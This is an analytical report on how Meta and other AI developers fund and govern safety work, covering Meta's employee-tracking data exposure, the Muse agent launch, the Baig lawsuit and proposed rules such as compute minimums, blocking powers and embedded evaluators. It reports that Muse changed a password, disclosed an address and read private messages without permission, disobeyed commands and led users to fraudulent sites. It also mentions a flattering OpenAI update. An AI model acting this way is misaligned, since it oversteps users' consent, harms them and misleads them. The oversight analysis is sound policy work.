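Figures that OpenAI published on its own would help less. The company has released its models' perplexity scores over time, which measure how well the models predict text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI announces in July 2027 that it has delivered the full 20 percent, outsiders won't be able to verify that either unless the company also lets them see the records behind the number.

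## Data collection, product launches and safety objections at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had conflicts in 2026 mainly about data and launch dates, whereas staff and managers at OpenAI argued over chips. Meta recorded its employees' computer activity to train AI, then left the recordings accessible to its whole staff. Later that year, three people told journalists that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had ordered the release of an AI agent despite known safety problems.

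The claims about Meta have four grades of support. An admitted claim is one that Meta or its executives have accepted. A documented claim appears in an internal record that journalists or a court have seen. A reported claim comes from people who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. An alleged claim comes from one side of a dispute, without outside confirmation. A statement by Meta in its own favour is not an admission and needs support like any other claim.

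### What Meta recorded and why

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The programme, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), collected this data to train agents, AI systems that operate software on a person's behalf. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that said AI models were good at coding but lacked basic skills "like choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" and employees would direct and review them.

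Zuckerberg told employees that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such recordings. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* took these remarks from a leaked recording. A company can also generate artificial data instead of recording staff, but Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told TechTarget for *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* that such data lacks people's unpredictable reactions, for example when a window moves.

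Meta was already paying its employees, so recording them for an extra hour probably cost it little. Much of the possible harm was to the employees, because private messages, passwords and tax forms can also pass through a work computer.

*Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* reports that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites, and Meta confirmed the approximate number to Reuters. Some employees complained that the tool used up a month's home internet allowance within days. At launch Meta gave staff no way to opt out, but it promised to use the data only for training and never for performance reviews. It also said the tool would not read files or attachments and that safeguards would protect sensitive information.

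In written answers to employees, Meta admitted that the tool would capture messages that colleagues abroad sent to someone in the United States. It also admitted that it could not find or delete one person's data, because it separated the recordings from employees' names. European law requires companies to be able to do this. The Irish privacy regulator said Meta had told it that neither European employees' data nor screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". This does not establish what else the recordings contained.

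### The warnings

Employees objected as soon as Meta announced the programme. A cybersecurity engineer asked how Meta would protect the data, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. Bosworth replied that it was "tightly controlled". Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’* reports that he also responded to fears of a leak by asking how any of the data could end up in "the open".

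More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against MCI by the end of May, and the number later passed 1,800. The Hacker News user reasonableklout posted the petition's text in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petitioners wrote that employees had asked about privacy reviews, including the kind Meta requires before it processes employee data, but had not received a completed one. They said executives could opt out, and took this as a sign that Meta's leaders had limited confidence in the safeguards. They also said the tool would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information, and warned of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure".

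The petition also listed earlier failures. In 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords as plain text. In March 2026 an AI agent gave an employee wrong instructions, and following them exposed sensitive user data to other employees. A manager assessing MCI therefore had recent evidence that Meta could lose control of data inside its own systems, although neither incident showed how likely another was.

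The most technical warning came from an employee who had examined the tool's log files with Claude's help. Reuters reports that she concluded Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, which gave the tool access to employees' code changes, the web addresses they visited and anything they copied and pasted. She also concluded that MCI stored this material without encryption, less securely than the original software did.

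Other employees replicated the analysis, but its findings remain allegations. Meta called them "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined to answer detailed questions. The post later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether the company had removed it.

In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Employees themselves had to recognise a sensitive task before starting it, and the change did not protect recordings that Meta already held.

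### 45,000 tables

Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said that the company discovered on 18 June that employee data was exposed and dealt with the problem within four hours. The fix did not hold, and Meta had to lock the data down further, according to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026). An internal security notice on 22 June said that the exposure covered employee data in 45,000 tables of Hive, a system for storing very large datasets. According to the notice and three employees who spoke to WIRED, anyone inside the company could have opened the tables.

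*Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta had cut 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, which implies that it had about 72,000 employees at the time. In the voice assistant example, a reviewer worried that four hundred people could open customers' recordings. The number of tables is a weaker measure of the scale of the exposure, because a table can hold ten rows or ten billion and the notice did not give the number of people affected.

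The exposed material included full prompts to AI systems, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data, according to internal records that Paul and Singh describe in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*. Some press accounts add tax and medical records, but the evidence for that is weaker. One employee wrote that they, like thousands of others, had opened such records on a work computer. This shows that the tool could have captured the records, but not that they were in the exposed tables.

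Meta rated the incident SEV 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5, according to Quartz (2026). The company said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and an angry employee quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* also saw no evidence of malicious access. Meta has not disclosed how completely it logged who opened the tables, so it is unclear how reassuring these statements are.

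Meta paused MCI on 22 June, four days after finding the problem. A source told Paul and Singh that the tool was still recording that afternoon, and Meta said switching it off for everyone would take time. For those four days, the company kept adding recordings to a store it knew had been open, though it may have believed its first fix had worked.

| What Meta said | What came out | Grade |
|---|---|---|
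| Access to the data was tightly controlled | Anyone in the company could open it | Documented |
| The tool affected only US employees | It also captured messages from colleagues abroad | Admitted |
| The focus was on how people use computers, not on screen content | The exposed tables included private conversations and full prompts | Documented |
| Safeguards protected sensitive information | The tool stored some of it without encryption | Alleged, and Meta disputes it |

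### Controls that lagged behind collection

Bosworth told employees on the day of the pause that the rollout had fallen short of the standards in MCI's privacy review. His statement shows that Meta had done a review and set standards for the programme. The petitioners' complaint that nobody would show them a completed review can still be true, because Meta may have finished it without sharing it or finished it after they asked.

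The reviewers had apparently said what the programme needed, and Meta still collected data for two months without meeting their standards, so late involvement is not the obvious explanation. It is unclear whether anyone checked the system during that time. Engineers under pressure to deliver data can build something slightly different from the design that a privacy review approved. To catch the difference, a reviewer has to test the finished system before it stores its first recording, for example by trying to open the tables from an ordinary employee's account.

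In the MCI case, Meta's controls lagged behind its data collection. The public record contains no evidence that a manager refused a request for security engineers, and no figure for what Meta spent on protecting the data. Meta may have paid for good controls and then configured them badly. The engineer who questioned Bosworth and the employees who petitioned objected to the programme, and the petitioners demanded that Meta stop collecting the data rather than spend more on protecting it.

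Meta's choice of when to begin recording is still some evidence of its priorities, since no customer was waiting and no law set a date. The group that developed MCI had about 100 researchers and was one of the company's most important AI teams, according to NDTV. Its members needed the data to build better models, while a leak would harm tens of thousands of their colleagues. Microsoft had faced a similar choice with Recall, another product that stored pictures of people's screens.

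The lapse also reduced the amount of data Meta collected. Business Standard reported on 15 September that MCI was still suspended, so Meta had gone about twelve weeks without new recordings, after collecting for only two months. A few weeks' delay in April to test the access controls would have meant less lost data, if testing would have found the fault and if the exposure was what kept the programme suspended. Employees' opposition may also have kept it suspended.

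The people whose data leaked were unusually well placed to respond because they worked for the company, could read its internal notices and knew how to file an incident report. One of them filed the report that preceded the pause. Customers whose data sits in a badly protected table usually don't know that the table exists.

Meta has said that MCI is suspended, not cancelled, and would be optional if it returned. Kasriel promised to restart it only when Meta was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls". He did not say who would test the controls or what result would be good enough.

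Accounts of what Meta gained from the data conflict. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that month that it had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if researchers had used the data only in experiments. In another leaked recording, Bosworth said the employees' campaign had made Meta worse because it made change harder. Engineers who read that may hesitate to sign another warning, even though the exposure showed that this one was justified.

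### The release of Muse

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can operate apps and websites for its user. An October 2026 report in The Indian Express says Zuckerberg met two senior executives in August to discuss a competing agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees. Meta had been holding Muse back over safety concerns. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg, afraid of falling behind, declared Muse ready despite the risks. Meta released it on 8 September.

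Two of the three said that executives Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman knew about failures in recent tests. In one test, Muse changed a user's password without permission. The Indian Express also reports that in trials with Meta's employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. These faults are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can spend a user's money without the user first acting on its bad advice.

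A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse "for several months to make sure we got this right". Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, also said that Meta already had a version it could have released by April, when it introduced the Muse Spark model that now powers the agent. That would make the delay about five months, much longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next training run.

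The delay and the order could both have happened. Meta could have spent the spring and summer repairing Muse, and Zuckerberg could then have ended that work sooner than he would have without a competitor. Neither side has said whether engineers fixed the known faults between the August meeting and 8 September, which is what matters for safety. The report of the order relies on three unnamed people. The account of the delay comes from a named person who runs the product and has an interest in presenting it as safe.

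The account reports that Wang and Friedman knew of the concerns, but not that they objected. If safety staff advised against the release and Zuckerberg went ahead, he overruled them. If Wang and Friedman agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable, the decision looks more like the company's most senior manager accepting a risk. In both cases, Zuckerberg accepted the risk and was also the person who most wanted the product released.

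The episode resembles the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, except that Meta was not obviously about to lose everything. It could have offered an agent to its 3.5 billion users a month later, and Instinct had a tiny fraction of Meta's staff and computing power. But OpenAI released its own agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse, so if Meta had waited a month, it would not have been the first large company to release one.

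By October, people had downloaded Muse more than 6.6 million times, and 1.8 million used it every day. The Indian Express judged that the decision had paid off so far, with only a few safety problems. In one, Muse gave a user's address to a Facebook Marketplace seller without permission. In another, it read a user's private text messages without permission and mentioned their contents to the user.

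A month of good results is weak evidence that the release was safe. If Muse seriously harmed one in every million daily users, that would be about two people a day, and many of them might never notice or might complain only to their bank. A successful launch can also make the next one riskier, as shortcuts do in Rasmussen's account.

Written objections would show much more reliably than memories of a meeting whether Meta's managers overrule safety staff. Court papers from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta show that safety staff objected in writing to minors' access to a different product, AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Later memory can't distort these messages, and their writers did not know that a court would read them. But lawyers suing a company choose which messages to quote, and an objection alone does not show how managers weighed it or what they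 changed in response.

### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit

An older dispute at Meta more closely resembles a refused security request. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He claims that WhatsApp had too few security staff and that Meta put user growth ahead of safety. According to Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025), he also claims that 1,500 engineers could open users' personal data without leaving a trace and that criminals were hijacking up to 500,000 accounts a day.

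These claims are all allegations. Up to 500,000 hijacked accounts a day would be at most about 180 million a year, and criminals may take over the same account more than once. The claim about engineers' access would be difficult to check afterwards, even with Meta's help. If the system kept no record of who opened a file, investigators could confirm from its design that access was possible, but not how often anyone had misused it.

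The exposure of MCI's data makes it harder to dismiss the idea that Meta could give far too many people access to sensitive data. It does not confirm Baig's account, because it involved employees' data in another system, more than a year after he had left.

Meta fired Baig in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that less than two months earlier, he had told Zuckerberg that he had tipped off the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. A month before he was fired, he also told Meta that he had complained to the Labor Department about retaliation. Baig says the company used "poor performance" as a pretext. Meta denies retaliating, and the Labor Department dismissed his complaint.

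The timing suggests that managers may have fired Baig because he had gone to the SEC. Alternatively, he may have gone there partly for protection because he already expected to lose his job. His suit describes three years of retaliation, so by his own account the conflict was well under way before he contacted the SEC.

Federal magistrate judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026 but left Baig free to file again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had neither adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules nor set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Kim, 2026) adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls.

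These rulings concern which warnings the whistleblower law protects. The judge did not decide whether 1,500 engineers could open users' data or whether WhatsApp needed more security staff. A security chief who is right about a serious weakness can still lose such a case if he told his managers that it endangered users but not that the company was hiding it from investors.

By October Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint. *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 28 October Meta was asking the judge to dismiss it permanently. The company argued that Baig was repeating theories the court had already rejected, and that he still had not shown that the managers he accuses of retaliation knew about the reports he says are legally protected. If the judge agrees, the case will end without a trial of his security claims. If she lets it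 continue, Baig's lawyers could request his staffing requests and the replies he received. Those records would be far better evidence about WhatsApp's security budget than either side's account.

### Safety hiring and capital spending

Meta has also been recruiting people for safety work, including the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems. Hiring specialists who have built such tools is a real commitment. Ethics staff at other companies told researchers that they kept losing internal arguments, and the new hires' reputations may help them in similar disputes. But hiring them doesn't show how many engineers and chips they will control, or whether they can stop a launch.

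Meta planned to put up to $145 billion into AI in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. It made a profit of more than $26 billion in the first three months of 2026. Unlike the firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, Meta was not short of cash, so if a security team there went without engineers, it would have been because the company put other priorities first.

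The safety hires and the $145 billion in capital spending are not directly comparable. Most capital spending buys data centres and chips, which a company uses for several years and shares among all its teams. Salaries are a yearly cost, and a list of new recruits leaves out existing safety staff and those who left.

If Meta employed 100 safety researchers at the $400,000 a year assumed for the voice assistant's engineers, their pay would total $40 million, or 0.03 percent of the $145 billion in capital spending. If they could also use 1 percent of what that spending buys, including chips, their share would be worth $1.45 billion, about 36 times their pay. Comparing only salaries with capital spending would give the same 0.03 percent whether or not the researchers had any of those chips.

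The job cuts are just as hard to interpret. AFP reports that they help pay for the AI investment, but at the same assumed cost per employee, cutting 8,000 jobs would save about $3.2 billion a year, roughly 2 percent of the planned investment. Meta moved another 7,000 employees to new work. The totals don't show how many people in both groups had been reviewing products, limiting access to data or answering incident reports, which matters more for safety.

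## Rules that protect safety budgets

Managers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta made the decisions described above under few outside constraints. Researchers, lawmakers and courts have since proposed or created rules that would either set the resources that safety work receives or give someone besides managers a say in them. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, so they have to be judged by which failure each one addresses and how easily a company could comply only on paper.

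### Reserved shares of money and compute

One remedy for underfunding is to reserve a minimum share of the budget for safety in advance. Gan notes that in 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That would be a large change. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If safety work had received 6 percent of that, the share Anthropic measured for one week in 2026, it would have cost about $250 million. A third would have been about $1.4 billion.

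The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes legal minimums for the share of compute that goes to outside customers and to safety research. In its example, a frontier developer must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Without the customer minimum, a company could meet the safety minimum by cutting service to customers, without reducing its capability research.

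| Capability research / safety research / customers | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 (Gan's starting point) | 100% | 100% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 (safety minimum only) | 100% | 162% |
| 5 / 25 / 70 (both minimums) | 32% | 162% |

The last row may overstate the slowdown. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would also improve models' capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which raises the pace to about 45 percent. Five times as much safety compute speeds up learning by only 62 percent, so much of the proposal's effect would have to come from the extra time.

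OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips quarter after quarter. An enforced minimum safety budget would have prevented this. If the minimum applies to every developer, it also weakens the pressure in the race models, since no company falls behind a domestic competitor by obeying it. Foreign competitors are a harder problem, although the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if US development halted.

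But a minimum doesn't ensure that a company spends the money well, which mattered a great deal in the example of the three stores of recordings. A minimum share of compute also wouldn't have helped the voice assistant's security team, which needed engineers.

A company can also meet a minimum safety share by relabelling other work as safety work. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to see whether an experiment serves safety or capability.

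The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and code of everything they run on compute reserved for safety research, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum share of compute reserved would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if all of it went to capability research, and rise once the rules worked.

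Publication could also lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the results less informative about the models they sell. Publishing the details of AI security work could help thieves. Developers could get around the customer minimum by buying training data that an outside firm generated with their own models. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

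The group regards fixed shares as second best because they slow development most at an early stage, when extra time is worth less than it will be later. It would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could then choose the cheapest way to stay under the limit, which might be a safer design that uses more compute. But the assessors would have to judge the likelihood of events that have never happened, and companies would press them for low numbers.

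IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests a rule that applies only after automated research crosses a danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move compute and staff from the dangerous activity either to safety and resilience or to serving customers and building new applications. A company that moved them all to customers and applications would be following the policy without adding to its safety budget.

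### Power to stop a launch or a training run

Safety staff whom managers overrule need someone who can stop the launch and who doesn't answer to the manager who wants it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises the chief executive or a delegate, who then decides. Above them, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's attorney general made this power a condition of the company's restructuring in 2025. The committee reports to the foundation's board. Under the restructuring terms, its chair, Zico Kolter, could not sit on the board of the business.

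Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and a trust that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's framework refers such decisions to internal councils. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so a committee that blocked one of his launches could hardly count on staying in office. OpenAI's committee therefore looks the most independent of these on paper. Its independence matters most when the company has had no recent public incident that makes staff concerns hard to ignore.

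Giving a reviewer credible power to stop a launch can also increase the safety budget. Suppose a two-month delay would cost the voice assistant $20 million in sales, and its security team asks for engineers who would cost $8 million. A manager who cared only about sales would pay for them if they reduced the chance of a blocked launch by more than 40 percentage points. The effect disappears if the manager expects the reviewer to give in, or if the reviewer sees the product so late that refusal seems unreasonable.

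#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where a team can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

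The argument may be right, but it shows how little a voluntary rule can bind a company. The pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic changed it so that it no longer applied in that situation. Nine months later, Anthropic's managers again used their own judgement when they postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule obliged them to.

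Outsiders can't easily check such a delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see training start. It also says Anthropic's October share filing had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. It considers the delay real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Safety commitments in documents for investors may be more reliable than the same commitments in an essay, although they protect investors and not the public.

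#### Legal power to block

Governments could instead hold the power to block or delay deployments. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and be accountable to the government. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would give the government legal authority to block or delay a deployment. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

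In November Amodei went further, Mathur reports, proposing that companies be required to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and that regulators be able to block training and internal use as well as sales. Safety staff could then raise problems before the company had spent its training budget and announced a release date. Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future models. Anthropic's experimental wait is 14 days, while the AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

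Amodei said voluntary commitments by individual companies were not enough, because one careless developer could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. He also opposes using a federal law to weaken liability. Under his approach, a company that complied with the law would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The company would then bear some of the cost of harm to others, at least up to what it can pay.

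The blogger thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that the reports and tests would constrain companies much. Leading developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the requirements but revealed little. He claims that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's AI law and another for its real decisions. To keep companies from satisfying the law with paperwork alone, a regulator would need its own tests and a standard for failure.

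### Legal duties to provide resources

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits companies to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information and compute. Systemic risk means large-scale harm to the public from the most capable models, so a company that takes the code seriously has to consider harm to people outside the company when it decides what resources are appropriate.

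Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act binds all five whether or not they signed, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The Commission has only been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to establish in practice what "appropriate" means. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

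Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the management of a bank, insurer or other financial firm to "allocate and periodically review the appropriate budget" for keeping its computer systems secure and running. Management also bears ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk, so it can't leave a security chief who doesn't control the budget to deal with a shortage. Financial supervisors have been able to enforce the act since 17 January 2025. The duty doesn't apply to AI developers as such.

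Such a duty helps against underfunding that happens by default, as it did with the voice assistant. If the executives had been required to review the security budget as a whole, someone would have had to explain why the access logs were still missing. The duty is less useful if the executives hear the explanation and agree with the cut.

Neither text sets a budget amount, and a company can formally comply by having its board approve whatever the managers had already planned. It could also call a budget appropriate after counting its own losses but not its customers'. A supervisor who disagreed would need records of what was requested and refused, because the approved budget shows only what was granted.

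### Outside auditors and evaluators

AI developers have so far accepted a milder outside check than the government inspections that reduced injuries at California workplaces. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft did not sign it.

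The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders has four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which says the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A weak control can pass that test if the company never intended it to be strong. The quoted text also sets no minimum size for the internal team, so a company could comply with a team of three people.

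Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies will work out standards among themselves. Illinois's audit law gives outside checks a legal basis that the accord lacks. An audit protects a safety budget only if auditors ask about resources. If they only compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan, they will miss a staff shortage that the plan doesn't mention.

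#### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers with employee-like access, comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. By October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

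This arrangement could keep evaluators from being involved too late, since those already working inside the company can see a training run before it ends. They can also compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

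Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs approval before it publishes. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies choose their own evaluators, according to CNA, while banks can't choose their supervisors.

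Budgets may be among the hardest facts for evaluators to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to make public. An evaluator might therefore learn exactly how much compute safety work received but be able to say publicly only whether it seemed enough. That would still be useful if the evaluator could also say whether safety's share of compute had risen or fallen since the last review.

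Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. A company could meet those conditions and still choose a sympathetic evaluator, give it a narrow question, or end the arrangement after a critical report. METR has some protection against a narrow question because it can disclose that Anthropic removed evidence and whether its conclusions relied on that evidence, but it has no comparable protection against losing access.

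### Employees who report problems

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting and tell their directors about the reports they receive through it.

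The law helps most when a manager rejects a warning, because the warning can still reach directors without passing through that manager. It could also produce a written record, which outsiders usually lack. But it defines catastrophe narrowly, roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that a team has four engineers instead of ten would seldom meet that standard on its own, and neither would most of the privacy complaints at Meta. The law also doesn't protect product engineers, who may be the first to notice that a test was cut short, unless their job includes assessing catastrophic risks.

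A company could satisfy the law with a reporting channel that nobody trusts. Employees may also report something that the law doesn't protect them for reporting. Attaullah Baig faced this problem when he sued Meta under a different statute.

### The duty of directors

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow shareholders to sue directors who fail to oversee the company. The shareholders must show bad faith, not just a poor decision about a budget. Bad faith usually means that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or knowingly ignored warnings from one.

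*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened this duty. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company had followed some food-safety rules, but its board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

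By contrast, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against SolarWinds's directors in 2022. Shareholders had sued after Russian hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but these had not reported to the full board for about two years before the attack. The judge found that the oversight might have been poor, but that the directors had not acted in bad faith and the company had broken no law that would have put them on notice.

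Model safety is plausibly as critical to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. The doctrine therefore gives the developer's directors a strong reason to create a committee and receive reports, which the White House accord also asks for. Those steps could protect the directors without adding any engineers to the safety team. But the reports also create a record of what the directors knew, so a board that repeatedly reads that testers lack time or staff takes a greater legal risk by doing nothing.

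Even a successful suit against directors does little for the people a product harmed, because any damages normally go to the company. Insurance also reduces the directors' personal financial risk. Tying executives' pay to security, as Microsoft has done, affects executives more directly, but the board has to choose a measure and make it a large enough part of their pay to influence them. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so Delaware court decisions don't bind the courts that would hear a case about its directors' duties.

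### Which rules could have changed the documented cases

The answers below are inferences. They assume that the rule had already been in force and that someone had enforced it, and the public record doesn't show how the managers would have responded.

| Decision | Rule that could have changed it (inference) | Rule that probably would not have (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys in 2021 | An outside audit that compared its practices with those of other cloud providers | A reserved share, since the money could have gone to other security work |
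| Microsoft left the AD FS weakness that Andrew Harris reported | A power to order a fix or a warning, held outside the product team | A whistleblower law limited to catastrophic AI risks |
| OpenAI gave the Superalignment team little compute | A reserved share with yearly amounts and audited records | A power to block releases, since the team lacked chips for research |
| OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 | A power for testers to delay the launch | A reserved share, since OpenAI had already paid for the tests |
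| Meta recorded its employees before its controls met the privacy review's standards | A test of the finished system by someone who could delay the first recording | A minimum share of compute, since nothing suggests that a lack of chips caused the exposure |
| Meta released Muse despite reported test failures | Outside tests with results published before launch | A legal power to block that covers only catastrophic risks |
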